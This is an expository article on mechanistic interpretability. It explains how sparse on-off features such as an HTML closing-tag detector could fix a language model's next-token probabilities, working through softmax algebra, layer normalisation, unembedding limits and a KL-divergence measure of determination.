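# Sparse features that fire on specific tokens and determine next-token predictions

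## Background: tokens, features and how a model predicts the next token

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what such a network computes, describe its internal state in terms of features, which are properties of the text that the network represents, such as "this passage is in German". Most features are sparse, meaning they are inactive on nearly all text. Some sparse features turn on at a particular token or in a particular context and seem to determine the prediction when they are on. For example, a feature might turn on after the HTML tag that closes a paragraph and fix the probabilities of three possible next tokens. If a model contains such a feature, a person can state completely when that part of the model is active and what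 it does, which is rare in this field.

### From tokens to probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, looks up a vector for each token (its embedding) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

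A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one, so that the vector at "the" can come to carry the fact that the passage is a mathematical proof. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the size of the residual stream. The numbers in the middle are the activations of the MLP's neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two updates at layer $l$ roughly as

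$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = x^{(l)} + \sum_h \text{attn}^{(l,h)}, \qquad x^{(l+1)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}\big),$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads and each head's output depends on the current position and all earlier ones.

After the last layer the model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per token in the vocabulary:

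$$\ell = W_U\, N(x_{\text{final}}).$$

The entries of $\ell$ are the logits, one raw score per token. The normalisation $N$ typically divides the vector by a measure of its size and then applies learned weights. Elhage and colleagues fold the learned weights into the neighbouring matrices, so only the divisor varies from text to text. Because of this divisor, the same contribution from a feature moves the logits less when the rest of the residual stream is large.

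The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}.$$

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. If the logit of C rises by 2, the probabilities become about 42%, 16% and 42%. A's probability falls although its logit is unchanged, but the ratio of A to B stays the same because $p_A/p_B = e^{\ell_A-\ell_B}$. Adding 2 to all three logits would change none of the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

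A transformer can make some predictions without any layers. Elhage and colleagues consider a model that goes straight from embedding to unembedding, with logits given by $W_U W_E$, where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. At best, this model can learn how often one token follows another. Larger models keep this direct path, and it seems to help them predict pairs like "Barack" and "Obama". So when a model makes the same prediction after every occurrence of a token, the cause may be the token's embedding rather than a feature that a later layer computes.

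### Features as functions and as directions

Interpretability researchers use "feature" in two senses at once. A feature is a function of the input: given the text up to some position, it returns a number, zero if the property is absent and positive if it is present. It is also a direction in activation space, the space of the model's internal vectors. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, join the two in one formula,

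$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where $x$ is an activation vector, $b$ a constant, $d_i$ the unit-length direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(x)$ its strength. The function can be complicated. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the text, and that only the step from strengths to activation vector is linear. They also offer three working definitions of a feature, since they had no single one they trusted.

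Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) divides the idea that features are represented linearly into two conditions. Features combine by addition, and a feature's intensity corresponds to the length of the vector it adds. A feature may still need more than one dimension. For example, some models place the days of the week around a circle. The condition on intensity is hard to apply to features that act as switches, because they are only on or off. Hewitt (2026) reproduces both conditions in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, along with a footnote about binary features, which take only the values 0 and 1. According to the footnote, such features may exist and may not need to scale continuously.

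Both conditions fail in Hewitt's own experiments. A single vector, added to a model's activations at four different strengths, steered the model towards four different tasks. Two other vectors each steered towards a task of their own, and their sum steered towards an unrelated one. One possible objection is that Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent, so they may look nothing like what the model produces on ordinary text. Hewitt replies that nobody has a good definition of "natural" that would exclude them, but he grants that some directions may behave linearly. It therefore seems necessary to test each feature to find out whether half the strength has half the effect, the same effect or a different one.

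### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time, but it stored more when the features were sparse, which caused some interference between them.

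Interference is a false reading caused by overlap between feature directions. If two unit directions have a dot product of 0.1 and the first feature is active at strength 3, a reading along the second direction gives 0.3 even when the second feature is absent. Subtracting 0.5 and then applying a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the false reading. Sparsity makes this practical because features that are rarely active are rarely active together. Because of interference, a weak reading on a feature thought to determine the next token may be spillover from other features.

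Superposition is one explanation for polysemanticity, the older observation that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In the small one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to respond to more than one feature. But the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives cases where neurons look polysemantic even though there are no more features than neurons. For example, a network can compute the product $xy$ as $(x+y)^2/4 - (x-y)^2/4$. One of its neurons will then fire when either $x$ or $y$ is large, which looks polysemantic, although the problem involves only two quantities.

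Bricken and colleagues give an example with four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. The model has one neuron, which can only be on or off. If the neuron fires only in the first context, the model can give the correct token a probability of 1 there, but must split its probability equally among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires in the first two contexts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the second arrangement, in which the neuron determines the prediction but represents two unrelated contexts.

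Researchers now disagree about how polysemantic neurons in current models are. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the classic evidence for superposition. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) have one main function. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also found that neurons are sparse and can be described concisely. Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons.

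Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. A neuron can still fire on unrelated inputs. For example, one of theirs adds "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The same neuron can also look like a clean detector or a mixture depending on which range of its activations is examined. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that neurons' strongest activations were about as interpretable as those of learned features, but that neurons were noticeably less interpretable than features when the examples came from the whole range of activation.

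### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features do overlap, reading off single coordinates will not recover them. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard version. In the notation above, an encoder computes the strengths and a decoder rebuilds the vector:

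$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions $d_i$. There are usually far more of them than dimensions in $x$; Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million on GPT-4. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1,$$

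the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, with $\lambda$ setting the trade-off. The penalty stands in for what one would really like to limit, the number of active features, and it has a side effect. If a single feature of true strength $a$ is active, the loss is $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature that is really at 1 comes out at 0.9, and one below 0.1 vanishes.

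Gao and colleagues avoid this shrinkage with a TopK autoencoder, which keeps the $k$ largest strengths at each position and sets the others to zero:

$$f = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2.$$

A TopK autoencoder needs no sparsity penalty, because $k$ fixes the number of active features directly. But whether a feature is active then depends on the strengths of the other features. With $k = 2$ and candidate strengths of 5, 4 and 3, the third feature is off. If the second feature's strength were 2 instead, the third would be on, with its strength still at 3. When a feature in a TopK autoencoder appears to switch on or off sharply, this rule may be the reason.

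A transcoder has the same form as an SAE but learns to reproduce an MLP's *output* from that MLP's input. Dunefsky and colleagues train theirs to minimize $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$, where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output. A per-layer transcoder does this for one MLP, while a cross-layer transcoder also learns to predict contributions to the outputs of all later MLPs (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026).

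Both methods return a dictionary regardless of what the model is doing. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses separate notation for the vectors of the network's unknown features and those of the dictionary features, which are meant to approximate them but may not.

### Firing, switching and settling the prediction

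One dictionary feature that Cunningham and colleagues examined fires mostly on apostrophes. It also fires weakly on other punctuation, and it doesn't fire on some apostrophes, such as those in contractions like "don't". When they removed the feature from the residual stream, the logit for "s" fell the most. This is good evidence about when the feature fires and which next token it makes more likely. It doesn't settle whether the feature is on-off, because its activations cover a range of strengths and nobody has shown that the range is meaningless. It also doesn't show that "s" has the same probability every time the feature is on.

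A feature can have one of these properties without the other. For example, an on-off feature might add exactly 3 to one token's logit whenever it fires, with only one rival token in play. If the rest of the residual stream leaves the two tokens level, the favoured token gets 95%. If the rest of the stream puts it 3 behind, it gets only 50%, so the feature doesn't settle the prediction. Conversely, a feature with graded activations could put a token anywhere from 10 to 15 ahead of its rival. The token's probability would round to 100% throughout that range, so the feature would settle the prediction without being on-off. The claims that a feature fires in a context, that it is on-off and that it settles the prediction therefore each need their own evidence.

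Researchers first define the feature exactly and work out on paper whether the model could implement it. They then search for candidates among neurons and SAE features, and test when each candidate fires, whether it is on-off, and how much of the prediction it determines. They can also build features in by hand, first into synthetic activations and then into whole models, so that they know the right answer in advance and can score interpretability methods against it. They must then judge whether those scores are informative about models that weren't built by hand.

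## Specifying an on-off feature and working out whether it can fix the prediction

The closing-tag example comes from an Alignment Forum post by Tom Angsten, who was trying to replicate the sparse autoencoder work of Bricken and colleagues and began to wonder how interpretable a correct feature should look. Angsten imagined a feature that is 1 when the preceding text is an HTML closing paragraph tag and 0 otherwise. The feature has no effect on the prediction when it is 0 and fully determines the prediction when it is 1, in which case only three tokens can come next, in fixed proportions. Suppose they are a line break (70%), the start of an opening tag (20%) and the start of another closing tag (10%). These percentages are illustrative, as are the logits and strengths in the calculations that follow.

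So far this describes only the text. Angsten calls the feature "ideally interpretable", meaning that no other set of features would describe this part of the data more clearly, but concedes in a footnote that several smaller features (is a tag, is closing, contains the letter p) might do better. For a model to represent the feature as a single direction, its earlier layers would have to compute it, and the rest of the model would have to turn it into the right prediction. Angsten assumes the earlier layers can do this and examines the effect on the prediction.

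### Fitting three probabilities

The setting is the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, in which the autoencoder reads the 512 neurons of the only MLP. Nothing comes after that MLP except the final normalisation and the unembedding. If we leave the normalisation aside for now, the feature adds a fixed pattern to the logits, scaled by its strength:

$$p = \text{softmax}(a\,l + c).$$

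Here $a$ is the feature's activation and $l$ lists its logit weights, one per token. The vector $c$ holds the logits the model would produce if this feature were zero and everything else were unchanged. In a deeper model, the feature could also affect the logits through later layers, and the formula would then cover only its direct effect.

Angsten drops $c$, on the grounds that at least one component of $a\,l$ is much larger than anything in $c$ when the feature is on. With $a = 1$, the ratios between the three tokens are then

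$$\frac{p_2}{p_1} = e^{l_2 - l_1}, \qquad \frac{p_3}{p_1} = e^{l_3 - l_1},$$

and because the three probabilities sum to almost 1,

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{l_2-l_1} + e^{l_3-l_1}}.$$

Each ratio can be any positive number, so suitable weights can produce any fixed three-token distribution. For probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, the weights relative to the first token are 0, $\ln(0.2/0.7) \approx -1.25$ and $\ln(0.1/0.7) \approx -1.95$. Angsten concludes that the architecture imposes no constraint in the on-off case.

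The algebra is right, but it assumes that the other tokens have almost no probability and that $c$ does not affect the three favoured tokens. A large enough $l$ ensures the first condition but has no effect on the second, although it is supposed to ensure both.

### How large the lift has to be

Call the amount by which the feature raises the top token's logit the lift, $h$. The other two favoured tokens get $h - 1.25$ and $h - 1.95$. If the three favoured tokens would otherwise be at a logit of 0, the share of probability left on the rest of the vocabulary is

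$$\frac{S}{S + e^{h}/0.7}, \qquad S = \sum_{j\ \text{not favoured}} e^{c_j}.$$

If a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, all with logit 0 before the feature acts, a lift of 10 is far larger than any entry of $c$. It still leaves about 69% of the probability on other tokens, because there are so many of them. A lift of 15 leaves about 1.5%. Once the share is small, cutting it by another factor of ten takes about 2.3 more units of lift. So the lift has to make the target token's exponential outweigh the *sum* of the other tokens' exponentials, and exceeding each logit separately isn't enough.

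Real logits differ across the unfavoured tokens. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) models the logit of the token at rank $r$ as roughly $\mu - \alpha \log r$. Keeping only the top few logits exact and filling in the rest from this line gave distributions close to the true ones, on average over four language models. If the unfavoured tokens follow such a line with $\mu = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, then $S$ is about 11 instead of 50,000, and a lift of 10 leaves only 0.04% of the probability on them. If $\mu$ is 5 instead, the same lift leaves about 5%. The lift a feature needs therefore varies with context, and a feature that easily excludes other tokens in one document could fail to do so in another, where some unrelated part of the model greatly raises the logit of a fourth token.

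### What the rest of the model does to the ratios

Without dropping anything, the ratio between two favoured tokens is

$$\frac{p_2}{p_1} = \exp\big(a(l_2 - l_1) + c_2 - c_1\big).$$

The lift cancels in this ratio, so adding 100 to all three logit weights would push the probability of every other token close to zero but leave the ratio unchanged. The term $c_2 - c_1$ remains in full, however large the feature's weights are.

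Even small variations in $c_2 - c_1$ matter. The target ratio is $0.2/0.7 \approx 0.286$. If $c_2 - c_1$ is 0 in a typical context but varies between $-1$ and $+1$, the ratio ranges from 0.11 to 0.78. If only the second token's logit changes, the three probabilities go from about 80%, 8% and 11% at $-1$ to 52%, 40% and 7% at $+1$. All the probability is still on the right three tokens, but the feature has not fixed how it is divided among them.

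The exact condition follows from comparing two contexts, $x$ and $x'$, in which the feature is on at the same strength. The feature's own term is the same in both, so the two next-token distributions match if and only if

$$c_i(x) - c_j(x) = c_i(x') - c_j(x') \quad \text{for all tokens } i, j.$$

In other words, the rest of the model may raise or lower all the logits together but may not change the differences between them. If the other tokens have negligible probability in every context, only the favoured tokens matter, so $c_2 - c_1$ and $c_3 - c_1$ must each be constant wherever the feature is on, though not necessarily zero. For example, if $c_2 - c_1$ is always 0.5, a feature with $l_2 - l_1 = -1.75$ gives the right ratio.

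Most of this difficulty disappears when a feature predicts a single token, because there is no ratio to preserve and a large enough lift brings the token's probability arbitrarily close to 100%. The closing-tag feature is harder because it predicts a mixture of three tokens.

Some of what goes into $c$ is harmless. The embedding of the tag's last token, for example, makes the same contribution after every closing tag through the direct path from embedding to unembedding. Components that respond to the wider context cause the trouble. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons of this kind in Pythia 410M, a small open language model. They raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency, which moves the prediction towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens. Suppose line breaks are ten times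 as common as opening tags. Their log frequencies differ by 2.3, so if such a neuron's multiplier changes by 0.43 between two documents, $c_2 - c_1$ changes by 1, which is enough to produce half of the swing above.

Training would push a model towards the condition if the text had the same proportions after every closing tag, since the training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the text, and any dependence on context would add to the loss. But the proportions in real HTML presumably depend on the page. A closing tag near the end of a page is more likely to precede another closing tag than one in the middle of an article, and a good model should take that into account. A real closing-tag feature would then rule out most of the vocabulary, and the rest of the model would partly set the ratios among the remaining tokens. Angsten's version is possible, but it depends on the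 text and the model's other components as much as on the feature.

### What the final normalisation changes

Angsten sets aside layer normalisation as a weak nonlinearity. It is worth putting back, because it changes the argument in both directions. The full formula, as Stolfo and colleagues give it, also subtracts the vector's mean and adds learned offsets. Let $a\,v$ be the vector that the feature adds to the final residual stream and $r$ everything else, both with their means already subtracted. With the learned weights folded into $W_U$ and the learned offsets ignored, the logits are

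$$\ell = \frac{W_U(a\,v + r)}{s} = \frac{a\,l + c}{s}, \qquad s = \frac{\lVert a\,v + r \rVert}{\sqrt{D}},$$

where $D$ is the width of the residual stream. The feature now contributes to its own divisor. As $a$ grows, $s$ grows in proportion, so the contribution from everything else, $c/s$, shrinks towards zero, while the feature's own contribution, $a\,l/s$, levels off.

For example, suppose $r$ has a length that makes $s = 1$ when the feature is off, and $v$ is equally long and perpendicular to $r$. Then $s = \sqrt{1 + a^2}$. With the same weights and the same swing of plus or minus 1 in $c_2 - c_1$ as before, the ratio of the second token to the first is as follows.

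| Length of the feature's vector relative to the rest | Multiplier on its logit weights | Multiplier on the rest | Range of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.20 to 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.22 to 0.42 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.26 to 0.32 |

The range narrows toward 0.286, so Angsten is justified in ignoring $c$ if the feature dominates the residual stream. But a feature ten times as long as everything else combined would be unusual. With a feature of ordinary size, the context still has a good deal of influence.

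Even a feature that dominates the residual stream can raise logits only so far. The essay *The Geometry of LLM Logits (an analytical outer bound)* uses the fact that normalisation bounds the vector's length to derive a bounded region that must contain every reachable set of logits, though some points in it may correspond to no text. A simpler bound is enough here. The normalised vector has length $\sqrt{D}$, so no token's logit can exceed $\sqrt{D}$ times the length of its row in $W_U$. With a width of 768 and rows of length 1, a single token's logit can reach at most 27.7. If the vector raises three tokens with perpendicular rows equally, each can reach only $\sqrt{768/3} = 16$, which still leaves only about 0.2% of the probability for 50,000 other tokens with logits of 0. Seven such tokens would reach 10.5 each and leave about 17%. Under these assumptions, a three-token feature fits within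 the limit, but the probability left for other tokens rises quickly as the feature favours more tokens.

The context can also disturb the prediction by changing the divisor $s$. Stolfo and colleagues studied "entropy neurons", which write large vectors into directions that the unembedding matrix almost ignores. In GPT-2 Small, this matrix maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 logits, and a dozen or so of those dimensions have hardly any effect on the output. Writing to them increases $s$, which shrinks all the logits together. The researchers replaced individual neurons' activations with their averages, once letting the divisor change and once holding it fixed. Holding it fixed made no significant difference for randomly chosen neurons but a large one for entropy neurons, where in some cases the direct effect on the logits was only a small fraction of the total.

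Suppose an entropy neuron shrinks every logit by a fifth after some closing tags but not others. Even if the differences $c_2 - c_1$ and $c_3 - c_1$ were zero throughout, the 70/20/10 split would become roughly 63/23/13 where the logits shrink. A lift of 15 would become 12, raising the total share of 50,000 level tokens from 1% to about 16%. With normalisation, the whole expression $[a(l_2 - l_1) + c_2 - c_1]/s$ therefore has to stay constant, as does the equivalent expression for every other pair of tokens that matters. Looking only at a feature's logit weights would miss the change in scale.

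### Limits from the unembedding matrix

The three logit weights can't be chosen freely, because $l = W_U v$ and $v$ has far fewer entries than there are tokens. The reasoning above assumes they can take whatever values are needed. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) first stated the general problem. If the matrix of true log-probabilities, with one row per context, has a rank that exceeds the model's width by more than 1, the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context, however good its other layers are.

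That result covers all contexts at once, whereas a single feature needs something more modest: one direction that scores its chosen tokens above all others. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, give the condition exactly for tokens that should be equally likely. Treat each token's row of $W_U$ as a point in space. There must be a direction $e$ along which the chosen tokens have equal scores and every other token has a lower one,

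$$w_i \cdot e = m \ \text{ for chosen } i, \qquad w_j \cdot e < m \ \text{ for all other } j.$$

The chosen points form a face of the solid that encloses all the points, so scaling $e$ up drives the other tokens' probabilities to zero. Unequal targets such as 70/20/10 add little difficulty. As long as the three points don't lie on a line (and three corners of a solid never do), a fixed extra vector can set the second and third tokens' logits $1.25$ and $1.95$ below the first's, while a large multiple of $e$ keeps the other tokens' probabilities near zero. The normalisation limits how large that multiple can be, so in practice the logit gap between the chosen tokens and the next best one also matters.

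Zucchet and colleagues prove that, for a large vocabulary, some unembedding matrix can handle every possible set of $k$ equally likely tokens if and only if the model's width is at least $2k$. For three tokens, the required width is six, and the construction assigns each token its own number $t$ and places it at the point $(t, t^2, \ldots, t^6)$. Scoring the tokens along a direction then amounts to evaluating a polynomial of degree at most six, apart from a constant that is the same for all of them. The polynomial $-(t-t_1)^2(t-t_2)^2(t-t_3)^2$ is zero at the three chosen tokens and negative at all the others, as the condition requires.

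Language models are hundreds or thousands of dimensions wide, so counting dimensions is no obstacle to the closing-tag feature. But the theorem is about the best possible matrix, and a trained matrix has a structure of its own. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) gives the familiar example of "king", "queen", "woman" and "man", whose vectors form an approximate parallelogram. If the parallelogram were exact, king plus woman would equal queen plus man, and the same would hold for their logits:

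$$\ell_{\text{king}} + \ell_{\text{woman}} = \ell_{\text{queen}} + \ell_{\text{man}}.$$

If a feature raises "king" and "woman" to 10 each, "queen" and "man" must average 10 too. "King" and "woman" can then have at most half of the probability between them, however much the feature raises them. According to the same paper, Chang and McCallum (2022) generalised this to other groups of words that lie in a small subspace.

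It can also be impossible to give a single token a high probability. *Stolen Probability* (2020) showed that some words take probability from others because of where they lie in the embedding space. If a token's point lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' points, its logit is a weighted average of theirs, so at least one of them always scores at least as high. Such a token can never have the single highest probability, so no feature could give it 70%.

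Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, checked how often this happens. For each token, they looked for an input that ranks it first. A quick search found one for most tokens. For the rest, they used a slower exact method, a linear programme that either finds such an input or proves that there is none. They also allowed for a bias term in the output layer, which the earlier analysis had left out. They found tokens that could never rank first in 13 of the 143 translation models and none of the 7 language models. These tokens were mostly rare and noisy. An investigator could adapt the exact method to the closing-tag feature by fixing the three tokens' relative scores at 0, $-1.25$ and $-1.95$, then maximising their margin over the rest of the vocabulary within the limit on the vector's length.

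Later work suggests that the bottleneck is less of a problem for features like this one. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, prove that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) compares models with the next-token distributions in their training data. It also describes how to bound the error that the bottleneck causes by finding the table of logits that best fits those distributions, with the rank limit of a 2.8-billion-parameter model as the only constraint. The bottleneck can account for at most the error that remains in that table.

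The harder question may be whether training finds the solution. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) trained transformers on an artificial language in which each sequence repeats one symbol, so the right prediction is always obvious. A model of width 2 or more can in principle predict the symbols almost perfectly. Their models, which had a width of 576, learned the language with small vocabularies but learned it less well as the vocabulary grew. With the largest vocabulary, 131,072 symbols, none of the learning rates they tried worked properly. They attribute this to the output layer, which compresses the training signal on its way back to the rest of the network. In the real models they examined, 95% to 99% of the signal's magnitude was lost there.

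Learning is harder still when several next tokens are possible. Zucchet and colleagues trained a small transformer on text generated from known three-word statistics, so they knew the true distribution after every pair of words. Among pairs that occurred equally often, the model did worse when more words could plausibly follow, and it typically erred by giving probability to words that should have had none. They also analysed the noise that comes from training on one sampled next token at a time. Each sample raises only one of the favoured tokens, which scatters the favoured logits around their mean. In their simplified analysis, the lasting error from this noise is proportional to $(k-1)/k$ for $k$ possible tokens, so it is zero for one token and two-thirds of its maximum for three. A trained closing-tag feature would therefore probably produce slightly wrong ratios and give some probability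 to wrong tokens, even if the text followed the rule perfectly.

### A graded feature for comparison

In Angsten's second example, the ideal feature is graded, which makes it harder to work with than an on-off feature. Suppose many documents describe the weather on some day and then say "The temperature that day was", followed by "cold", "mild" or "hot". The day's actual temperature, which a reader can infer from the earlier text, determines the probabilities of the three words. The ideal feature is a single number, and changing it moves the prediction smoothly from one distribution to another.

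With one feature of variable strength $a$ and a constant $c$, the ratio between any two tokens is

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{c_i - c_j}\,\big(e^{l_i - l_j}\big)^{a}.$$

As $a$ increases, this can only rise, only fall or stay constant. Angsten points out that real text does not have this restriction, so a model might need two or more features to represent a single quantity. An on-off feature avoids the problem because it has only one strength when it is on, so the restriction has no effect.

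The restriction applies only to ratios, so a single feature can still make "mild" most likely at middling temperatures. For example, if the logits of "cold", "mild" and "hot" are 0, $a - 1$ and $2a - 4$, then "mild" is the most likely of the three when $a$ is between 1 and 3.

| Strength $a$ | Cold | Mild | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| 2 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 12% | 88% |

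"Mild" rises and then falls, although its ratio to "cold" only rises and its ratio to "hot" only falls. The constants $-1$ and $-4$ are essential here. They could come from a separate on-off feature that recognises the phrase "The temperature that day was". Without them all three words would start level at $a = 0$, and "mild" would be at its most likely there. (Angsten does consider constants of this kind, and notes correctly that they rescale the ratios without changing the shape of the curves.)

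The general rule for a token's probability comes from differentiating the softmax:

$$\frac{dp_i}{da} = p_i\,\Big(l_i - \sum_j p_j l_j\Big).$$

The sum is the average logit weight under the current distribution. It can only increase with $a$, because its derivative is the variance of the weights. Once the average passes $l_i$, the token's probability keeps falling as $a$ grows. So a single feature can make a token more likely and then less likely, but never the reverse.

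A ratio that changes direction needs more than one feature, at least in this simple setting. For example, one feature could raise the log of the ratio of "mild" to "cold" by 1 for each unit of temperature, while another stays off until the temperature reaches 3 and then lowers it by 2 for each further unit. The log ratio rises to 3, then falls back to 0 at a temperature of 6. Anyone who looked at only one of the features would find a partial and rather puzzling pattern, which is Angsten's worry about interpretability.

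Even this rule can fail under layer normalisation. Suppose $l_i - l_j = 1$ and $c_i - c_j = 1$, with the feature's vector perpendicular to the rest as before. The log ratio is then $(a+1)/\sqrt{1+a^2}$, which rises from 1 at $a = 0$ to 1.41 at $a = 1$ and falls back towards 1 as $a$ grows. The ratio itself rises from 2.7 to 4.1 and falls again, with only one feature. A small reversal in a real model therefore isn't proof of a second feature.

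### A definition of determination

The condition on $c$ is all or nothing, and real features will mostly miss it by some margin. To measure the margin, take $n$ contexts in which the feature is on, drawn as they occur in ordinary text. Let $p_x$ be the model's next-token distribution in context $x$, and let $\bar{p}$ be the mean of those distributions. Determination is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between each distribution and the mean:

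$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \text{KL}(p_x \,\Vert\, \bar{p}), \qquad \text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so a score of zero means the feature fully determines the prediction, and larger scores mean it determines the prediction less. The score also equals the entropy (the uncertainty) of $\bar{p}$ minus the average entropy of the $p_x$. It therefore measures how much information the rest of the context provides about the model's next token once we know the feature is on.

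In the earlier swing, the three tokens have probabilities of 80%, 8% and 11% in half of the contexts and 52%, 40% and 7% in the other half. The mean is 66%, 24% and 9%, and the score is about 0.074 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The mean distribution has an entropy of 0.84 nats, so the rest of the context accounts for about 9% of the uncertainty that remains when the feature is on. If each context instead made one of the three tokens certain, in proportions of 70, 20 and 10, the score would be 0.80 nats and the rest of the context would account for all of the remaining uncertainty. The feature would then only narrow the choice to three tokens, and the rest of the context would determine which one came next.

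A model can score zero and still predict incorrectly. It would score zero if it gave 60%, 25% and 15% after every closing tag when the true split was 70%, 20% and 10%, or if it put the same 1% on the same wrong tokens every time. A score of zero also doesn't show that the feature is responsible, since the embedding of the tag's last token could produce a constant prediction by itself. Estimating the score in a trained model therefore takes baselines and interventions as well as a sample of contexts. For a graded feature, the contexts should also share roughly the same strength. Otherwise a temperature feature that controlled the three words perfectly would get a poor score because some days are hotter than others.

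## Finding candidate features in neurons and sparse autoencoders

An investigator can look for the closing-tag feature in a trained model's MLP neurons or in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. Neurons are part of the model, so reading them requires no second network. The nonlinearity also acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to align with single neurons. A dictionary can hold far more features than a layer has neurons, including features that spread over dozens of neurons. But it only approximates the model, and its contents depend partly on how researchers trained the autoencoder.

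In principle, a single neuron could compute the closing-tag feature. Suppose the tokeniser splits the tag into `</`, `p` and `>`, and attention heads have copied the two earlier tokens to the current position. The neuron then has three inputs, each equal to 1 when the right token is in the right place and 0 otherwise. If it adds them, subtracts 2 and applies a ReLU, it outputs 1 after a closing paragraph tag and 0 everywhere else. Bricken and colleagues say that MLP layers are well placed to compute conjunctions of many tokens, such as this one.

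### Token detectors in OPT

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched for such neurons in OPT, a family of open models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT models use ReLU, so a neuron is either exactly zero or active. They recorded only which it was, which let them run the study on a single GPU. They loaded one layer at a time and ran more than 5 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, mathematics, code and forum posts through the models.

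In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of neurons never fired on a sample of over 20 million tokens. These "dead" neurons were in the first half of the network, where the remaining neurons also fired rarely. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers handle shallow patterns, such as particular words, and that a large model has enough neurons to dedicate some to individual patterns. They concede that a dead neuron may respond to something too rare to appear in their sample.

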